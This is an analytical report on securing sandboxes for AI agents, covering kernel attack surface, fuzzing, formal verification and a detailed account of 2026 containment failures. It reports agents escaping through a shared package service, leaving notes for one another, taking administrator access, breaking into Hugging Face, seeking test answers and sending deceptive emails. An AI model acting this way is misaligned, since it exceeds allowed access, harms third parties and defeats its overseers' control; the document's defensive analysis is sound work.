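An operator has to trust much more than Firecracker's 50,000 lines of code. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) ran the same small workloads on plain Linux, in ordinary containers, in gVisor and in Firecracker, and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines ran at least once.

| Setup | Kernel lines that ran | Compared with plain Linux |
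| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Linux | 63,163 | – |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 23% more |
| Containers | 90,595 | 43% more |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 44% more |

Surprisingly, both sandboxes use more of the host's kernel than a program with no sandbox. Much of the extra code is additional branches inside functions that plain Linux also uses. However, an agent has far less control over this code because it can't call most of the kernel directly. Containers allow all but 44 system calls, while Firecracker makes only 36 and restricts their arguments. The number of permitted calls is therefore probably a better guide to the attack surface, and the number of lines a better guide to how much code has to be correct. The study covers versions from early 2020, and both projects have changed since.

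Products also add their own code around the hardened core. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agent sandbox that uses Firecracker because of its small set of devices. Each virtual machine has no network card, so all traffic has to go through a program on the host that checks it. The design is sensible, but the project adds about 25,600 lines of its own code, half as many as Firecracker has. Its first version also runs without Firecracker's jailer, a helper program that limits what Firecracker can do if a guest takes it over. Two products that use Firecracker can therefore differ a lot in security.

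The same is true of machines within one company. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 access keys in one agent's startup file and, on another agent's machine, a credentials file that any program could read. The company had also applied some protections to only some machines. A common setup would have helped, whichever sandbox it used.

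Speed is a weak reason for agents to use anything less secure than gVisor. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when an agent opens a connection and slows sequential file reads by 20–40%. The agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model, so their users would hardly notice the slowdown.

### Continuous testing

Fuzzing is the most common form of continuous security testing. A program generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to the software and checks for crashes. Google runs fuzzers around the clock for many open-source projects, and its kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, tests both Linux and gVisor. The argument for pooling effort is strong here because a test takes the same work whether the software has ten users or ten million, and one repair helps all of them.

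New code benefits most from testing. Ghosh wrote 15 fuzzing programs for the parts of Tracekit Box that handle untrusted data, and they led to nine findings, which he fixed. A company that writes its own sandbox has to find all such mistakes itself, without the years of testing it would get by adopting gVisor.

But even years of fuzzing leave many flaws behind. VentureBeat reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software that had survived decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing. As with Heartbleed, wide use had not guaranteed careful review. The finding also supports the case for shared code, because flaws found this way can now be fixed for everyone who uses it.

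Fuzzers are worst at finding logic errors, where a program runs normally but breaks a rule its developers intended. If a proxy forwards data that it should block, nothing crashes, so a fuzzer misses the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for such errors and finds that the simplest worked best. Small teams could use this method without much special equipment. It would help sandboxes most in their network filters, where logic errors seem to be common.

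### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

AI models now find flaws much faster than maintainers repair them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that maintainers had received 1,596 of the model's findings by 22 May 2026 and 97 repairs had reached the projects' main code. Outside reviewers had checked 1,900 candidates and confirmed about 91% as real. Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to check the results.

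By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, about 12%, had been fixed. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company. Even so, the number of flaws without a known fix had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500 in under six months.

A fix in a project's main code also takes time to reach users. The Linux distribution in the Trail of Bits test lacked fixes that already existed elsewhere, and in some cases nobody had marked the original bug as a security problem. The tester had chosen an older distribution for its stability, as many careful administrators do.

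A simple model shows why the repair delay matters more as both sides find flaws faster. Suppose defenders take 100 days on average to find a particular flaw, attackers take 300 days, and a repair takes 30 days to reach every machine. If each side's daily chance of finding the flaw stays constant, attackers find it first 25% of the time. They can also find it during the 30-day repair, which raises the chance that they find it before every machine is fixed to about 32%.

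Suppose AI makes both sides ten times as fast at finding flaws but leaves the repair time unchanged. Attackers still find the flaw first 25% of the time. But they now take 30 days on average to find it, the same as the repair time, so their total chance of using the flaw before the repair arrives rises to about 72%. Cutting the repair time to three days would bring it back to 32%.

Whether this favours one design depends on who maintains it. A company such as Amazon or Google can pay people to repair its own sandbox within hours. With a single design, they have only one backlog to clear, whereas four designs maintained by volunteers could easily have four. But if the single design's repair is late, every agent goes without it. Firecracker and gVisor also both depend on Linux repairs that their developers don't control.

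### A larger prize for attackers

A popular sandbox attracts more attackers. Since 2024, Google has offered $250,000 to anyone who completely breaks out of a KVM virtual machine in its test environment, which gives some idea of what such an attack is worth.

Defenders can pool their money too. A $250,000 reward for reporting a flaw would cost 25 cents per agent if a million agents shared the sandbox, compared with $250 per agent if only 1,000 did. But a criminal who could earn a dollar from each of the million agents would make up to $1 million, so even a generous reward might not persuade him to report the flaw.

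AI also reduces the protection that a small market share used to give. A sandbox that protects $20,000 worth of data isn't worth attacking if finding a flaw costs $100,000 of expert time, but it is if a model can find the flaw for $1,000. Rare designs will therefore probably attract more attacks than before, though attacking a popular design will still pay better. This weakens one of the better arguments for diversity, especially for obscure sandboxes that few defenders examine.

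### Proving that a sandbox isolates programs

Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. To write a proof, engineers describe mathematically how the hardware behaves and what the program should do. They then prove that the code always meets this specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

For a sandbox, the specification has to define isolation. A common definition imagines two machines, s and t, that differ only in the secrets inside one virtual machine. An observer in another virtual machine can't tell them apart, which mathematicians write as s ≈ t. The system keeps the secret if this is still true after both machines carry out the same operation:

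s ≈ t implies step(s) ≈ step(t)

If the proof covers every operation, no sequence of operations reveals the secret. A second property, integrity, means that one virtual machine can't change another's private data.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that an Australian team verified in 2009. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Testing and ordinary use had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification uncovered another 144. The 2009 proof showed that the code follows its specification, and the team added proofs of integrity and confidentiality over the next four years.

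seL4 also did well against human attackers. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, professional hackers received full control of a Linux virtual machine on a drone that used seL4. They could not get from there to the drone's flight controls. This is closer to the situation of an agent in a sandbox than most evidence about proofs.

A proof covers only what its model includes. After researchers published the Meltdown processor flaw in 2018, seL4's developers had to add protection for affected Intel chips, although nobody had found a mistake in the proof. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. All were outside the part that the proofs covered, in the specifications, the verification tools and the assumptions about surrounding software.

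CompCert, a C compiler, shows the same pattern more favourably. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first large successes of verification. In 2011 University of Utah researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with random programs and found wrong-code errors in all of them. CompCert's errors were in its unverified parts, and the researchers found none in its verified part after about six years of processor time.

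### Proofs for cloud hypervisors

In 2021 researchers at Columbia University applied the method to KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker relies on. They moved everything their security guarantee depended on into a core of about 4,000 lines and verified that core, leaving the rest unverified. This was a research version, and ordinary Linux still ships the unverified KVM.

Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is a similar core used commercially on servers with the company's Graviton5 processors. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the hypervisor can reach a customer's memory, processor state or devices only through this component. Chong, Dockins and colleagues verified the engine with about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which establish that the covered operations follow their specification, keep each virtual machine's data private and protect it from changes by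 others.

The proofs cover creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but do not yet cover PCI device management or all of the interrupt handling. They assume the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. Saidi says Amazon will let outside reviewers inspect the code and proofs, which matters because most customers can't judge the specification from a press release.

For agents, the largest gap is the network boundary. A proof that one customer's machine can't read another's would still hold if an agent sent all its files through a permitted website.

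### What happens if proof becomes cheap

Verifying Firecracker would take around 115 person-years at seL4's rate of about 435 lines of code per person-year, and verifying four designs of that size would take 460. The effort that proof requires is a strong argument for a single small standard, because hardly anyone would fund a second proof. Each new feature would also need to be verified, and the extra work would help keep the design small.

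The effort required for formal verification is now falling quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the output at a billion lines of proof, about 5,000 times as many as for seL4. A proof checker can process that many lines, though no person could read them.

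EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 small programs, which fuzzers use to test the libraries, never crash or misuse memory. These properties are much narrower than isolation, because a network filter that never crashes can still let the wrong data through. The guarantees hold for inputs under 64 MB, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, and most servers use other processors.

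Newer work is already reducing part of this limitation. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof for a complete Linux program on the x86 processors that most servers use. Amazon's proof requires users to trust the compiler, but the proofs in both of these projects don't, because they apply to the compiled program.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because the checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that inexpensive proofs could replace the race to patch vulnerabilities. Galois sells verification services, but the idea is plausible for small components with clear rules. If the effort fell a hundredfold, verifying a design like Firecracker would take about a person-year, and an industry could easily afford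 to verify four such designs.

People would still have to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. Several teams could save work by sharing one specification of isolation, but they would also share its mistakes.

This changes the value of a second barrier, as a variation on the earlier calculation shows. Suppose a sandbox has a 4% annual chance of a usable flaw, with 3 percentage points coming from its own code and 1 from the specification or the processor, which a second sandbox would share.

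| Protection | Annual chance of a breakout |
| --- | --- |
| One unproved sandbox | 4% |
| One sandbox whose proof removes 90% of the code flaws | 1.3% |
| Two unproved sandboxes, one inside the other | 1.09% |
| Two proved sandboxes, one inside the other | 1.0% |

With these numbers, proving one sandbox correct helps about as much as adding a second, and doing both adds very little beyond either one alone. An operator that already has a proved sandbox should therefore run the second barrier on a different processor or have a separate team write its specification. Another program that meets the same specification on the same hardware would leave most of the remaining risk.

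### Moving the policy into a second virtual machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) proposes a way to protect the program that enforces an agent's rules. In many sandboxes, only software, such as the host's operating system, separates this program from the agent. An agent that compromises that software can rewrite the rules and delete the logs.

Airlock puts the agent in one virtual machine and the enforcement program in another. The processor isolates the two machines from each other and from the host, using a feature of some Arm designs that encrypts or otherwise shields a virtual machine's memory. All the agent's files and network traffic pass through the second machine, which also holds the real passwords. The agent receives fake passwords, which the second machine replaces with the real ones in approved requests. The enforcement program's rules still apply if the agent takes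 over its own kernel.

The researchers adapted OpenShell to this arrangement and ran 12 agent tasks six times each.

| Measurement | OpenShell in one virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | +7% |
| Time spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | +33% |
| Data sent per second between agent and supervisor | – | – | 51–70% lower |

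Keeping a tamper-proof log in an outside service added another 4% to the task time. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long. Users would notice little of this because the agents spent over 70% of their time waiting for the model. The 7% figure is uncertain because the agents took a different number of steps in each run. No commercial processor with the Arm feature was available, so the researchers used a small development board that imitates it in software.

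With Airlock, an operator no longer has to trust the host's operating system to enforce the rules, but must still trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the second virtual machine. The researchers had to modify the firmware, and their changes add about 12,600 lines of code across the whole system. They don't address attacks on the hardware or misuse of services that the rules allow, and they can't rule out every hidden signal between the agent and the host.

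In the prototype, both virtual machines run Linux 6.12 on the same processor and firmware. A flaw in Linux would not automatically compromise both, because the agent can reach the second machine only through one channel for files and one for network traffic. But a flaw in the code behind those channels, or in the firmware, could defeat the design on every computer that uses it. Since the interface is so narrow, the second machine could probably run a much smaller kernel, perhaps one that has been proved correct.

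## The containment failures of 2026 and the guidance that followed

A proof or a second virtual machine protects only the routes it covers. In the failures that came to light in July and August 2026, agents mostly reached the internet by other routes, such as a package service they were allowed to use or a connection nobody had switched off. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking skill, in which a company asks a model to attack a practice target and turns off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the model can do.

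### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran one of these tests, ExploitGym, in containers with no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and passed them on. Many training and testing jobs shared it, and many of those jobs used the same login.

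OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in late August. Agents began misusing Artifactory in May, during ordinary training. They left notes for one another in it, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test made themselves administrators of the service, and on 4 July heavy use by agents crashed it. OpenAI blocked the known flaw, removed the shared login from new jobs and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day through another, previously unknown flaw.

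The agents were looking for the test's answers. They found exposed login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used them to break into the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Agents also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

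The software flaws that opened the way to the internet in this breakout were in a supporting service. The sandbox's own isolation also failed, but with less effect. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory, which had internet access.

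Diversifying the sandboxes would have made little difference here. If half the agents had run in gVisor and half in Firecracker, all of them would still have used the same package service. Repairing the service one flaw at a time didn't work either. OpenAI describes at least four separate flaws in it that agents exploited between late June and mid-July.

Artifactory also connected agents that were supposed to work alone, so an agent that found a way out could leave instructions for the rest. These shared notes make it more realistic to assume, as the earlier probability examples did, that a flaw in a design exposes every agent that uses it. Some agents, however, read the notes and declined to take part.

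OpenAI missed several warnings. A team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

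### Four AI companies and one evaluator

Anthropic's failures were simpler. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organizations. In four runs, Claude attacked the same company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour. In the last, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

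All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a wrong setting that neither company had noticed, although the earliest incidents date from April. Claude did not have to defeat any sandbox to get online, so the only barrier left was its own judgement. One of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

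Meta had the same problem. It blamed a wrong setting at Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to a statement reported in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face incident, in which its model compromised a website with the same name as the practice target. Google was the last to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four companies in late July.

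Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name without realizing that a real website used it, and a few models targeted the real site. This fits poorly with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents came from three different scenarios. The name clash may have been confined to one scenario, but more than one had the open internet connection. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

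"Misconfiguration" and "misunderstanding" are probably both accurate. Irregular sometimes gives models internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it. The same setting can be right for one test and wrong for another, so someone has to write down which setting each test needs. Irregular now plans to agree on each test's setup with its customers in more detail.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by September 2025 OpenAI had cited Irregular's tests for several models, and that Anthropic and the UK government used its scoring framework. The four AI companies compete and train their models separately, yet one supplier's mistake exposed all four. A list of the software in their own sandboxes would not have shown this dependence.

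Sharing a supplier also meant that one repair could protect every client. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular fixed the problem for all its clients before the first public disclosure on 30 July. If the four companies had used four evaluators, one mistake would not have reached them all, but each evaluator could have made its own, and Anthropic's discovery would have led to only one repair. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases found in a wider search by Anthropic came from evaluations by the same partner, which supports the view that the fault lay with this supplier.

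Sharing a supplier did not lead to better scrutiny. Four of the world's richest AI companies used these tests, yet the open connection lasted for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs during them would have exposed the problem sooner. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether any other clients had been affected.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a British test

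Frontier Security, an American company, reported the Moonshot case after testing the Chinese developer's Kimi K3 model. Frontier built its test environment with Inspect, an open-source toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the environment allowed some outgoing traffic, including to GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model fetched answers from outside instead of solving the problems, according to Forkast.

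Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* calls this an escape, but the network settings permitted the traffic. Frontier calls it a leak in the sandbox, while the institute holds Inspect's users responsible. The dispute resembles the one over the Model Context Protocol, and a safe default would probably have helped here too.

The institute had a failure of its own that summer. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access to make a test realistic, so the model did not have to break through any barrier to plant malicious code in a real software project and send deceptive emails to real developers.

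| Test | What should have been closed | What failed | What the model reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own | The internet, except for software packages | Unknown flaws in the package service | Hugging Face's systems and accounts on other services |
| Irregular's, for four AI companies | The internet | A network setting and the communication about it | Real websites and company systems |
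| Frontier Security's, of Kimi K3 | Outside sources of answers | Network settings that allowed some traffic | GitHub |
| The AI Security Institute's | Nothing, since it allowed internet access | The model's restraint | A real software project and its developers |

### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training. By 18 August, many jobs with OpenAI's next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to the new environments, and safety research had priority.

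| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| All research containers must run in microVMs | Makes every sandbox meet one stronger requirement |
| Artifactory no longer serves research containers | Removes a shared part |
| High-risk jobs have network limits at the sandbox and again at the cluster | Adds a second barrier |
| Jobs and services can't change their own network limits | Protects one barrier if another fails |
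| All research environments get the same basic monitoring | Standardizes a layer that some of them lacked |
| Outside testers receive recommended security controls | Extends common requirements to suppliers |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has standardized the sandbox and added layers around it. None of these changes assigns different designs to similar jobs, so OpenAI has not adopted fleet diversity. Standardizing fits the earlier calculation for a laboratory that wants to avoid even one breakout. However, a flaw in the microVM software could affect a large part of OpenAI's research at once, leaving the network limits as the next defence.

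The microVM requirement alone would not have prevented the July breakout, because the agents escaped through a service OpenAI allowed them to use. Removing that service probably did more to prevent another breakout. But high-risk jobs may still use a shared service that provides cached copies of web pages. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to set up a relay on Hugging Face's website. Unless OpenAI has restricted the new service much more tightly, it could be the next common cause of failure.

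OpenAI now says that every security goal needs several independent controls, because a group of agents would then have to defeat all of them simultaneously. But agents can defeat controls one at a time. In July they got past one, kept what they had gained and moved on to the next. On 19 July, agents running a different model found stolen key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Independent controls help much more if the operator regularly erases partial progress, so that each attempt has to start from the beginning.

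OpenAI doesn't say whether the same staff or the same deployment system controls both network layers. If either does, one wrong rule could open both layers, even though an agent would need two separate flaws to break through them.

These changes are expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the incident at between $4 million and $15 million. An operator with four sandbox designs would have had to redesign and test four sets of network rules, which is a good practical reason to keep the design uniform during an emergency.

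### What the official guidance requires

The main American response was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly in October by the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test "super intelligence" agents, its term for the most advanced AI agents. The practices set requirements but leave the interface and implementation to the operator.

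Several of the recommendations correspond to that summer's failures. Under the guidance, operators should discard infrastructure after one use where possible and let agents communicate only through intended channels. They should limit network access to approved destinations and assume that agents will often find wrong settings and software flaws. They should also tell agents exactly which targets are in scope, a step that Anthropic thinks would probably have been enough to keep Claude off the internet. After an incident, operators should verify and strengthen containment before they restart, which OpenAI did not do well enough in early July.

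The agencies list defence in depth among the standard preparations. They also recommend sending all necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. That makes monitoring easier, but a single gateway has the same drawback as the single proxy in the earlier example. None of the ten technical controls under the first practice concerns whether sandboxes should share a design.

The agencies advise operators to have both people and AI systems try to break their containment before relying on it, and to work with independent auditors and evaluators. But Irregular was an outside evaluator, so an operator that follows this advice takes on another supplier whose test environment needs checking.

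Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It is for organizations that test AI models' cyber abilities, especially with some safeguards off, and does not cover agents in everyday use. Its key actions are to work out in advance how agents could misuse their tools and network access, give agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials, rehearse emergency shutdowns, and learn from incidents. These too are requirements that apply equally to a container and a microVM. The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the statement that there was no internet access appeared only in the prompt.

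The UK's AI Security Institute first paused the riskiest of its own tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced in October that most could resume. By then, the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. Live monitoring is a useful separate layer because it can catch an agent misusing access it legitimately has, which a stronger sandbox can't do.

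NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, encourages industry standards and open protocols that let agents work together securely. This is closer to standardizing interfaces than to standardizing sandboxes.

The American controls and the Australian key actions neither require an operator to use one sandbox design for all its agents nor encourage it to use several. That is reasonable when governments have so little evidence about which approach is safer. But it leaves each operator free to choose the most popular product, and nobody is responsible for tracking how many have chosen the same one.

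### The case for common tests

Buyers can't easily tell a good sandbox from a bad one. OpenAI (2026) had tested its environment beforehand and called it "highly isolated" in its first disclosure. Irregular's customers, among the most technically capable companies in the world, didn't know that their models were online. A small company comparing two sandbox products is much less likely to notice such a mistake, so it will probably choose by price, convenience and reputation. A supplier that spends more on isolation then has trouble proving that its product is worth more.

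Common tests would help. The simplest would run a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside machine the tester controls. This takes minutes and would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment. A harder test would assume that an agent has taken over each service it may use and check what that service can reach. OpenAI's Artifactory could reach the internet, so it would have failed this test even if nobody had found a new flaw in it. Other tests could check whether an attempted breakout sets off an alarm and how quickly the operator can stop the agent.

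Such tests measure results, so they work on any design. They could even encourage variety, since a new sandbox could earn buyers' trust by passing the same tests as a well-known one. Operators could also use them to compare two sandboxes by the type of attack each one stops.

But if every supplier takes the same test, it can miss the same flaws in all their products, and suppliers may learn to pass it without becoming much safer. Using AI models as testers would reduce both problems, because they can try new attacks each time. OpenAI is building tools for this. The American agencies advise using AI testers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. This advice is sensible because tests caused the harm in the summer of 2026.

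A certificate would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI warns that several small, unrelated changes can open a gap over days or weeks, and Irregular wants to recheck its environments before each run because a new website can take a fictional company's name at any time. A single test before purchase would miss both problems, so the operator has to keep testing its own installation with its own settings.

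Irregular plans to publish a white paper on safe testing and to develop shared standards with others in the industry. It has relevant experience, including from its own mistakes. But it sells evaluations, so it would benefit from a standard that suits the way it already works. Its customers and competitors should therefore have a say in the standard.

### How much a few cases can show

There were fewer separate failures than announcements. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all disclosed incidents at Irregular, but these had one main cause. The Hugging Face, Kimi K3 and British cases bring the number of causes to four. No agent in any of these cases reached the internet by breaking the sandbox's isolation software alone.

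This supports checking network rules and shared services before buying a stronger sandbox, but it doesn't show that isolation software rarely fails. Even if the four cases were a random sample, zero out of four would be consistent with a true share of up to about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with an open connection has no reason to attack the isolation around it, so these cases hardly tested that isolation. In the one case where agents did have a reason, they gained control of the surrounding virtual machine.

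The sample is not random. All four causes led to public incidents in tests of hacking skill, where models were told to attack something and often ran without their normal safeguards. OpenAI found that its production setup made its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. These conditions differ from those of an ordinary coding agent, although the misuse of Artifactory began in training tasks unrelated to hacking.

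The public cases also understate how often layered barriers work, because when a second barrier stops an agent, nobody outside the company is harmed and the company has little reason to announce it. None of these organizations ran two sandbox designs side by side on similar jobs, so there is no direct comparison between a uniform fleet and a mixed one.

Outside reviewers saw only part of the largest incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. Its agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory in May. Other companies may have had similar failures that they never found or disclosed. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, think even this incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds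 in the California, Illinois and New York laws on advanced AI. They want standard rules for what companies must report, to whom and how soon.

Such rules could improve the evidence on sandboxes if they covered near-misses, which the American agencies define as events that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not. An open connection that no agent has used yet would probably count, as would an agent that broke one barrier and stopped at the next. If each report also named the shared parts involved, researchers could start to measure how often two barriers fail together. The earlier calculations had to use invented numbers for this.
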